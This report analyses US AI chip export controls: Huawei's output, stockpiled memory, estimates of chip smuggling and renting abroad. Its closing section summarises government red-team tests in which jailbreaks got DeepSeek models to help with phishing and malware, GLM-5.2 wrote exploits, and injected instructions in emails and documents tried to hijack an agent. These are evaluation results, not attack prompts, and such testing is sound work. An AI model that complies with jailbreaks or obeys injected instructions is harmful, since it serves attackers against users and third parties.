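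The companies' accounts suggest that the new suppliers were poor replacements. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used financial data from 2012 to 2024 and found that being added to the Entity List reduced a company's revenue by 58%, its assets by 36% and its employment by 33%. It did not significantly affect solvency, so most companies shrank but survived. The data cannot show whether owners moved business to new, unlisted companies, so some of the apparent shrinkage may be displacement to another actor.

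Albertson and colleagues also cite several studies in which listed companies filed more patents and spent a larger share of revenue on research. The larger share is weak evidence of greater effort, because a company whose revenue falls by 58% can cut its research budget in half and still increase that share.

The best study of research spending examines an earlier rule, the 2007 US restrictions on exporting certain dual-use goods to China. Officials had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only goods in the 18 dropped categories.

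Imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and imports from all countries fell by 55.4%. If all these goods had come from the United States before the rule, other countries would have replaced 38% of the loss. The United States supplied only some of them, so the displacement rate to other foreign suppliers was below 38%. This calculation leaves out goods from Chinese producers and imports by companies that had not bought the goods before.

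The affected companies spent 49% more on research. Their patent applications rose by 65% in technologies related to the restricted goods and by 42% in other technologies. Related applications more than quadrupled among Chinese companies that already supplied them with such goods. The suppliers' increase is the strongest sign of domestic substitution because it was concentrated in the restricted technologies.

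National programmes may explain part of the increase in research. China adopted a long-term plan for home-grown technology in 2006, and the study's adjustment for local policies would not remove the effect of national support for particular technologies. But the response came mainly from companies that the state did not own, which is hard to explain by government orders alone. The study makes a good case that controls increased research, but a patent application does not show that a company can make a competitive product.

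### Japan's restrictions on South Korea

In July 2019, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) compares trade in these chemicals with Japan's exports of other products and its exports to other countries.

Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride to remove unwanted material from wafers. Japan's exports of the chemical to South Korea fell by 96.8% in the first quarter under the new rules and were still low in 2021. South Korea's total imports of it hardly changed, while imports from Taiwan and the United States increased. This suggests a displacement rate close to 1, though imports from those two countries had begun rising earlier, and the totals combine different grades of the chemical.

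The second chemical, photoresist, is a light-sensitive coating for wafers. Japan restricted only the type used in the most advanced lithography, and this type made up less than 1% of its product category by weight. South Korean imports of photoresist from Belgium rose to more than ten times their expected value, mainly because the price per kilogram increased, which suggests a switch to the advanced type. According to news reports, Samsung bought it from a joint venture between a Japanese company and a Belgian research centre. South Korea thus continued to get photoresist made with Japanese expertise, but from a country where Japan's licensing rule did not apply. Trade in the third chemical showed no clear change.

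South Korean companies also briefly stopped buying some chipmaking machines, perhaps because they feared running out of chemicals. But the published version of Makioka and Zhang's article reports that their production in South Korea later rose. Japan had imposed its controls alone, and companies in friendly countries could make the same chemicals within months. China's position is different because the Netherlands and Japan have joined many of the US controls on machines.

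### How much compute Huawei produces

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, each far more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or up to 6% at the extremes of the estimate.

Huawei's main chip this year, the Ascend 950, delivers about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates from the companies' published plans that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. These comparisons probably overstate Huawei's relative performance, because Nvidia's better software lets customers use more of each chip's capacity. Huawei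 partly compensates by linking hundreds of chips into one system.

SMIC does not publish its yield, which is the share of dies that work. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes yields on SMIC's advanced chips as poor. Huawei's design choices support this. It reduced its logic dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres when it came to depend more on SMIC, and smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. At a hypothetical rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones.

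Huawei looks much stronger when measured by its share of the Chinese market. Its head, Eric Xu, said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). *The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026) cites a projection by the research firm Bernstein that gives Huawei about 50% of the market and Nvidia 8%. But a supplier's share can rise because its rival has left, as happened with Chinese suppliers of military goods to Russia. Sales figures also exclude chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

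Displacement looks different when measured in compute, as a rough calculation shows. If Chinese customers would have bought a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output without controls, or 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and the controls stopped all of these sales, Huawei's entire output would replace 38% of the loss. If they would have bought a fifth, Huawei's output would replace 19%. The displacement rate to Huawei is lower than these figures if it would have made some of its chips without the controls. The rate for China as a whole is higher, because Cambricon and other Chinese companies also make AI chips.

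### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

Some of Huawei's output relies on foreign components rather than domestic substitutes. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the controls, using intermediaries to hide the real customer. They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die, and 805,000 in 2025, mostly 910Cs with two. Those chips needed roughly 2 million dies, some of which SMIC made. TSMC's dies alone could have been enough, so Huawei's output in those years is weak evidence that China could make the chips itself.

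Buyers can stockpile before a rule takes effect, as China did with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in between. Huawei's 910C chip uses eight stacks, so those shipments could supply about 875,000 chips, more than Huawei made in 2025. China's total stockpile reached about 13 million stacks.

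Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 separates Huawei's chips by the source of their memory. The last column below is a rough conversion that counts each Ascend 950 as half an H100 and attributes the rest of Huawei's compute to the 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from stockpiles or smuggling | 430,000 | 345,000 |
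| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign memory make up about a third of the units but 44% of the compute. On this conversion, a 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100, so Huawei's newer chip is weaker than the 910C, which often contained TSMC dies. Domestic substitution has increased the number of chips but lowered the performance of each.

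Even the figure for Chinese HBM is uncertain. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. If that memory is foreign, the 120,000 H100-equivalents in the third row are not domestic either.

Dies from SMIC also depend on foreign equipment. Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new US controls six months late or not at all, and that Chinese companies used the delay to order years' worth of machines. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024. A stockpiled machine is more useful than a stockpiled die because it can produce chips for years, but it eventually needs spare parts and servicing.

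### A protected market or a limit on output

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy inferior local chips until the controls left them few alternatives, and their orders then helped pay for better factories. CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* argues that the United States has underestimated other countries' ability to find substitutes since the 1980s, when tighter US controls on machine tools drove American makers out of business. But that industry already had strong Japanese and German competitors, so it was a much weaker chokepoint than advanced lithography.

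Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry anyway. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, years before the Huawei listing. On this view, controls on machines and memory limit what China's industrial policy can achieve. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910C chips in 2026 if it had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for all the logic dies China could produce. With Chinese HBM alone, it could make only 250,000–300,000.

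The result for 2026 partly supports both sides. Patel and colleagues expected total Ascend production to fall below 1 million chips without more foreign HBM, but it rose to about 1.5 million. They were nearly right about Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI estimates was enough for about 240,000 chips. However, Huawei still had foreign memory, and it partly got round the continuing limit on HBM by designing the 950PR to work with slower memory, which suits the early stage of answering a user's query better than the later one.

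Both accounts could be true, since controls can increase China's effort while reducing what the effort produces. Several observations would help to show which effect is larger:

- **Output after the stockpiles run out.** Epoch AI expects Huawei's compute to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. If teardowns found Chinese dies and memory in a much larger output, the limit would be weaker than supporters believe.
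- **Progress in uncontrolled products.** If Chinese companies improved just as quickly in types of chip and equipment that the United States never restricted, national policy would be the more likely cause. Faster progress in restricted types would favour the protected-market account.
- **The response to renewed sales.** If Chinese companies return to Nvidia when they can, the controls were protecting Huawei. If Beijing keeps them away, it was going to protect Huawei in any case.

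Nvidia's sales in China had stalled by June 2026, five months after the United States eased its licensing policy (ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). Beijing had discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, which suggests that Chinese chipmakers' protection from Nvidia no longer depended on US controls. That protection may still have begun with the controls, because Beijing could hardly have turned buyers away from Nvidia before Huawei had chips to sell.

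Huawei is currently limited by supply rather than demand. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported in September that Huawei had brought forward its next training chip by three quarters but admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand. A protected market does little to increase output while a shortage of parts limits production, though the profits can pay for future capacity.

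### Training with less compute

Better training methods can also replace chips. If a developer needs only a third as much compute to train a model of the same quality, its existing chips can do the work of three times as many. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that Chinese developers are adapting this way. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a high-performing model at a much lower cost than its American competitors. The paper credits better memory management and synthetic data, which is training material that AI models generate.

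Scarcity could encourage such work, because a company that cannot buy more compute benefits more from saving it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made with slower connections between chips to comply with the 2022 rule. Some of DeepSeek's engineering reduced the delays that slow connections cause. That engineering is the most plausible example of an improvement due to the controls, since a company with ordinary H100s would have had less need for it.

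Scarcity is less clearly the cause of the other savings. American developers with far more chips also try to make training cheaper, because they can use the compute they save to train a larger model or serve more customers. When synthetic data comes from another company's stronger model, the saving depends partly on that company's compute. Scarcity also created problems for DeepSeek. Patel and colleagues report that using Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model, and that most of the computing for its users' queries still ran on Western hardware.

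A better test would compare how much compute Chinese and American developers needed to reach the same benchmark scores before and after October 2022. If scarcity caused the savings, the compute needed should have fallen faster in China after that date, and fastest at the companies with the fewest chips. DeepSeek's success cannot show whether scarcity caused the savings, because companies that failed for lack of compute attract less attention.

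Methods that save compute also spread to competitors. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so companies with more chips could use them too. If one developer has 100,000 chips and another has 10,000, and both triple their efficiency, the first still has ten times as much effective compute. But the second can now train a model that would once have taken 30,000 chips. Greater efficiency therefore weakens a control meant to keep a developer below a fixed level of capability more than one meant to preserve a lead.

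## Court records, market surveys and reporting on AI chips

Chinese companies that wanted more compute than Huawei and legal imports could supply could use Nvidia's best chips mainly by buying smuggled ones or renting them in another country. Renting was generally legal until November 2026. Smuggling leaves some evidence in court records and in the Chinese market for restricted chips, but renting leaves less because no chip enters China and the renter may not have broken any law.

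### From alleged cases to a total

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its figures imply that legal imports and Chinese production supplied about 1.2 million more, so smuggled chips would make up 19% of China's compute at the bottom of the range and 57% at the top.

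The estimate combines two methods, one based on chips that left the legal supply chain and the other on sales inside China. The first starts with a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 that Epoch AI compiled from indictments and news investigations. The list totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case involves a student with six chips, and the two largest account for 89% of the total. One of these involves servers from Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer (141,000), and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that seems to have imported far more Nvidia chips than it installed (111,000).

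Epoch AI discounts these figures because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then assumes the reports are about 80% accurate and investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of all diversion. Its simulations draw each number at random from a range, but a rough calculation with midpoints illustrates the method.

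| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Add up all alleged or missing chips | 282,000 |
| Count three-quarters of the Super Micro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips | 190,000 |
| Take off 20% for inaccurate reports | 150,000 |
| Divide by a detection rate of 25% | 600,000 |

Epoch AI's own median for this method is 530,000.

### The effect of the detection rate

The last step multiplies the 150,000 detected chips by four to get a total of 600,000, which assumes that 25% of the trade is detected. Nobody has measured that rate. If it were 10%, the total would be 1.5 million, eight times the total of about 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's range for the accuracy of the reports, 61–94%, changes the total by a factor of only about 1.5. Epoch AI gives the range for the detection rate as 10–80% in its main text but 10–60% in a note. At 60%, the total would be 250,000.

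The 25% figure draws on research into other offences, which suggests that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that the detection rate for chip smuggling should be higher than for most smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can reveal many earlier shipments. This is a good reason to expect a higher rate than for drugs, but it does not establish a specific rate.

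A single detection rate also probably does not fit every case. A scheme worth billions involves more people and more paperwork than the sale of a few chips, so investigators are more likely to find it. If they have found 60% of the large-scale trade but only 10% of the rest, the same evidence would imply about 455,000 H100-equivalents, not far from Epoch AI's median. More than half of them would have moved in smaller lots.

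Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that US prosecutors brought another case in autumn 2026, charging a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. If those servers had the same mix of chips as Super Micro's, they would supply about 17,000 H100-equivalents. We would expect more such cases if the detection rate were low, but also if enforcement became tougher. According to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, the Trump administration has asked for enough money to double the number of officials working on export controls. A rise in prosecutions is therefore poor evidence of a rise in smuggling.

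### Counting sellers

The second method estimates how many sellers China has and how much each sells. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so many dealers advertise and talk to reporters. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found a similar number and spoke to 11. Many sold only dozens of chips a month, but one described an order for 2,000.

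Based on such reports, Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 sellers operated in 2024, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which multiply to about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 144,000 chips for the year.

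Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, since a dealer who claims large volumes looks more reliable to customers. The method also counts a chip twice if one dealer sells it to another. But a company that arranges its own smuggling doesn't need to advertise, and the 82% figure is a guess about how common that is.

For 2024 and 2025 together, the method based on sellers gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined it with the first method by averaging random draws from the two. This narrows the range, because the average is very low only when both draws are low. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than that of either method alone. The narrowing makes sense if the errors in the two methods are independent, but both rely partly on the same news reports and some of the same cases, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the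 published range.

### Estimates that share a method

Two earlier estimates seem to support Epoch AI's. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, then extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares the medians in H100-equivalents.

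| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's count of sellers follows the CNAS method. An error in the assumed sales per seller would therefore affect all three. Epoch AI's totals are higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newer, more powerful chips.

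CNAS also made a rough check that depends less on its model. It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the quantities sellers gave implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. But dealers can list chips that belong to other dealers or that no one has obtained yet, and CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable". The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade provides more independent support, though smuggling is not the only possible explanation.

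### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in Taiwan named Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of these servers went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. They also allege that the defendants used false records and non-working replicas to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff and US inspectors.

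The $2.5 billion is the value of what the company bought, though news reports often describe all of it as diverted. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, so Epoch AI counts between half and all of them as diverted.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, and Chang remains at large. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish the total amount or the guilt of the other defendants. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

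Economic theory predicts that companies with large lawful businesses will leave an illegal trade first. If the prosecutors are right, Super Micro is only a partial exception, because the company had a reputation to protect and employed people to enforce the rules, but some of its staff worked around them. An employee may gain from a sale while the company bears most of the risk. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors brought similar charges against nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, for illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

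Compliance checks stop some orders. In a separate case that Gerut describes, US prosecutors allege that three people placed an order in October 2023 for 750 servers worth $170 million, 600 of which contained restricted chips. One company's checks blocked the sale, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. Epoch AI rightly excludes attempts known to have failed from its estimate of what reached China, but an assessment of the controls should include them.

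### Megaspeed

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Some of the remaining 50,000 or so may have been in storage or in places Nvidia did not visit, and some may have gone to China.

The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In February 2025, Singapore began investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, according to its Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). In February 2026 it found insufficient evidence that the company's former chief executive had committed any offence in connection with those declarations, but its investigation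 of Megaspeed and six other people continues. Teoh reports that Malaysia's trade ministry said in November that it was checking whether any chips had left the country and that it had not cleared any company.

The most serious allegation came on 8 December 2026, when the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, for conspiring with Liaw, Chang and others to divert servers, including for Megaspeed and its customers. KSL's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* reports that the new indictment alleges Megaspeed presented itself as an ordinary cloud company while helping to divert Nvidia technology to China. The indictment charges three people but not Megaspeed, which is still under criminal investigation. US officials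 describe Shao as a fugitive, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. In ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025, company conducts probe* (2026), the company says its business is lawful, it has cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate. Nvidia's chief executive told US lawmakers in early December that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips, but promised to find out.

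According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a story written with AI tools, Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed in about February 2025. Prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, with Megaspeed as the real buyer. If the allegation is true, it is a clear example of displacement, because the hold changed the order's route without stopping the attempt.

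The new indictment also complicates Epoch AI's list, which treats Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases. Epoch AI believed that Megaspeed bought its servers from other suppliers. The list counts some servers twice if they appear in both cases, and it omits the orders through Japan if those went ahead and are in neither case.

The investigations show how hard it is for any one country to track a server. The servers in Singapore's case passed through the city on their way to Malaysia, and Singapore police needed foreign records to learn whether they had gone further. Singapore says that Super Micro gave it limited cooperation and that repeated requests to US authorities brought little help. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. It has instead charged people and companies with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about the servers. The Singapore Police Force's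 *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026) announced the latest of these charges in November.

Physical seizures are a much smaller risk to smugglers than the collapse of a whole scheme. The 102 servers that Malaysian customs seized in June and October 2026 were worth about $25 million, or 1% of the purchases in the Super Micro case. The Straits Times reports that the June shipment had been flown into the airport's free-trade zone and was bound for another Asian country. If smuggling through Malaysia was worth even $1 billion in 2026, smugglers would have had to send only about 2.6% more servers to make up for the two seizures.

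### The H20 ban

If tighter limits increase smuggling, the increase should have been visible in spring 2025, when the United States blocked further sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. By that April, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. In July, the United States agreed to allow sales again.

The Financial Times reported that restricted chips worth more than $1 billion were smuggled into China during those months. Epoch AI estimates that they were equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. China had been importing H20s equivalent to very roughly 50,000 H100s per quarter. If the ban caused all of this smuggling, smugglers replaced most of the imports it stopped.

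But smuggling was already common before the ban. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 52,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2024, more than the amount in the Financial Times report. The newspaper's report probably covered only part of the trade, so the two figures are not evidence that smuggling fell. Without a comparable figure for the months before, $1 billion in three months is not evidence of an increase either. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 cannot be used to test whether smuggling increased, because its model assumes that the largest sellers could handle more chips during the ban.

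The Super Micro case looks like better evidence, since the alleged $510 million in shipments began soon after the ban. However, buying that many servers would have taken almost five months at the company's average rate over two years, and many of them went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Southeast Asia before they allegedly reached China. So buyers had probably ordered most of them before April. Nvidia's more powerful B200 was also becoming available, and Epoch AI finds that diversion of the chip began in April. A company that wanted B200s would have had a reason to smuggle them whether or not it could buy H20s.

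The October 2023 rule is a more convincing example. Before then, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, Nvidia's modified H100. CNAS judged in late 2023 that smuggling was still fairly limited, and prosecutors date the start of the Super Micro scheme to around October of that year. By 2024 reporters were finding dozens of dealers. Demand for AI chips was growing quickly everywhere at the time, so the rule was not the only cause, but it did remove the closest legal substitute.

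Epoch AI reports that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted its ban on the H20, which suggests that some buyers treated the H20 as a substitute for smuggled chips. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and it is unclear whether smuggling recovered.

### Renting chips abroad

Epoch AI's estimate covers only chips that entered China, so it excludes chips that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia or elsewhere. Before the remote-access rule, a company could generally rent chips legally if it was not on a restricted list and did not use them for a forbidden purpose.

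The scale of renting is even less certain than that of smuggling. Teoh cites an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. If AI chips used a tenth of that 0.7 gigawatts, they would supply about 50,000 H100-equivalents. If they used half, they would supply about 250,000, and newer chips would provide more compute for the same power. Renting in Malaysia alone could therefore add a little or a lot to the compute that smuggling provides.

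Nvidia itself requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to at most 49% of their services. The cap limits how much any one partner depends on China, but not how much compute Chinese companies can rent in total, because they can use several partners.

Chinese companies had a good reason to sign contracts before the November rule, just as buyers of high-bandwidth memory had stockpiled before an earlier deadline. But they could rent only chips that were already available or about to arrive, and new supply was uncertain. Six days before the rule took effect, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. One banker said data-centre companies still reported more demand than they could meet. Shares in YTL Power, whose parent company is one of Nvidia's partners in Malaysia, had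 fallen by an eighth that week as investors tried to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed. These reactions suggest that investors thought Chinese demand was important to the industry, though they do not show how much compute Chinese customers were using.

### Which is easier to see

A rented cluster is usually easier for authorities to find than a smuggled one. It stands in a building with a known operator and a large electricity supply, and inspectors can visit it if the host country agrees. In Megaspeed's case, for example, Nvidia could count the 86,000 chips at the company's sites but not the 50,000 elsewhere.

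| | Rented chips | Smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The data-centre operator knows it | Often unknown outside China |
| User | The operator may know, but Malaysia does not require disclosure | Sometimes visible in Chinese sales and purchasing records |
| Purpose | Mostly hidden from outsiders | Mostly hidden from outsiders |
| Ability to stop the use | The operator can end access | Almost none once the chips arrive |

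Renting has less of an advantage when it comes to identifying who uses the chips. The customer on a contract may be renting for someone else, and company records can mislead. By November 2023, public records no longer listed Megaspeed's chief executive as a director, but Singapore's authorities identified the same person as one of its key controllers when they investigated in 2025. Smuggled chips are sometimes easier to link to a user. C4ADS found Chinese government records showing that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, most of them for institutions with ties to the government and defence industry.

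The biggest difference between smuggling and renting is that a government can do more about renting once it finds out. An American official who learns that a Chinese university has bought smuggled chips cannot get them back, but if the university rents chips in Malaysia, the operator can cut off its access. Renting can also hide smuggling, because a cloud company has a legitimate reason to import thousands of chips. CNAS modelled this as one of the two main smuggling routes, in which a real cloud company buys large numbers of chips and sends only some of them to China.

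### Prices, servicing and reliability

Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips often sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, though individual cases vary more widely. One broker charged $230 million for servers that had cost about $180 million, a mark-up of 28%. In another case, the price rose from about $50 million to $103 million. These mark-ups would cut the number of chips a company could buy on a fixed budget by 22% and 51% respectively.

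Much of the extra money goes to the smugglers. CNAS calculated that they probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the US government spent $55 million a year on enforcing all its export controls. But CNAS also cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. This suggests that the controls had not made every kind of AI chip scarce. Smuggled chips may still have been expensive to buy, because rents also depend on the age of the chips, electricity costs and how many small operators are competing.

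Servicing is a clearer disadvantage. Nvidia calls smuggling a losing proposition and does not service or support diverted systems, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*. The company has long played down the extent of smuggling, so it has an interest in making smuggled chips sound useless. Buyers who paid double the normal price evidently disagreed. Lack of support probably matters more for a cluster of thousands of chips, where one fault can interrupt a long training run, than for a single server. Failure rates would be the best measure of reliability, but owners of smuggled servers have little reason to publish them. Chinese companies that rent chips abroad avoid much of this problem because the operator can get support from Nvidia.

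Many buyers accepted these costs, which shows how much they preferred American chips. CNAS counted 22 notable AI models that had been trained entirely in China by 2025 and whose hardware was known. Only two of them were trained on Chinese chips.

### How much compute the controls denied

Whether smuggling defeated the controls depends on how much compute China would have had without them. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100-equivalents, was about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the world had about 22 million. The table compares two assumptions about what China's share would have been, holding fixed the 1.2 million that it got legally or made itself. The last three columns show how much of the shortfall smuggling replaced.

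| China's share without controls | Shortfall in legal supply | Smuggling of 290,000 | Smuggling of 660,000 | Smuggling of 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth (2.2 million) | 1.0 million | 29% | 66% | More than all |
| A fifth (4.4 million) | 3.2 million | 9% | 21% | 50% |

If China's share had matched its share of the world economy, about a sixth, the median estimate would give a displacement rate of 27%. These rates are probably too high, because some of the Chinese chips in the 1.2 million exist only because of the controls. Excluding those chips would make the shortfall larger, so smuggling would have replaced a smaller share of it.

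Adding 250,000 H100-equivalents of rented compute to the median estimate would instead raise the displacement rate, from 66% to 91% if China would have had a tenth of the world's compute without the controls, and from 21% to 28% if it would have had a fifth. Under most of these assumptions, the controls still denied China a large amount of compute through 2025, in some cases more than it had. They failed to do so only if smuggling was near the top of Epoch AI's range and China would have bought relatively few chips without them.

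## Safety tests of AI developers with restricted access to chips

One objection to chip controls is that they push AI development towards less careful developers. This is true only if development has moved to other developers, those developers take fewer precautions, and the controls caused both changes. There is good evidence that leading Chinese models have weaker safeguards against misuse than leading American ones. There is much less evidence that development has moved, and the claim that chip controls made any developer less careful rests on inference.

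### The same developers with different chips

The controls displaced some compute, as Chinese companies smuggled chips, rented them abroad or bought them from Huawei. But many of these companies would have built AI models anyway. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, was founded in 2019, three years before the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China. A developer that smuggles in an Nvidia chip gets the same chip it would otherwise have bought legally, unlike someone who switched from OxyContin to heroin, a more dangerous drug. The controls make AI less safe only if they change how developers behave or which models people use.

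Some compute may have moved to more careful developers. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, the chips that Chinese companies cannot buy go to other customers, including the leading American developers.

A restriction on AI models is more likely to move users from one developer to another. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Four days later Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. Foreign customers therefore had a capable substitute with weaker safeguards, but only usage figures could show how many switched.

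### Tests of safeguards

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. It tested them with public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted subjects in 95–100% of tests, compared with 5–12% for the US models. Open release alone does not seem to explain the difference, because gpt-oss is open-weight too.

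Results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

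CAISI also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 while it was working as an agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of 31 publicly available attacks worked. GLM-5.2 was more resistant than other open-weight models, but less resistant than closed American ones, to attacks that an automated system repeatedly improved.

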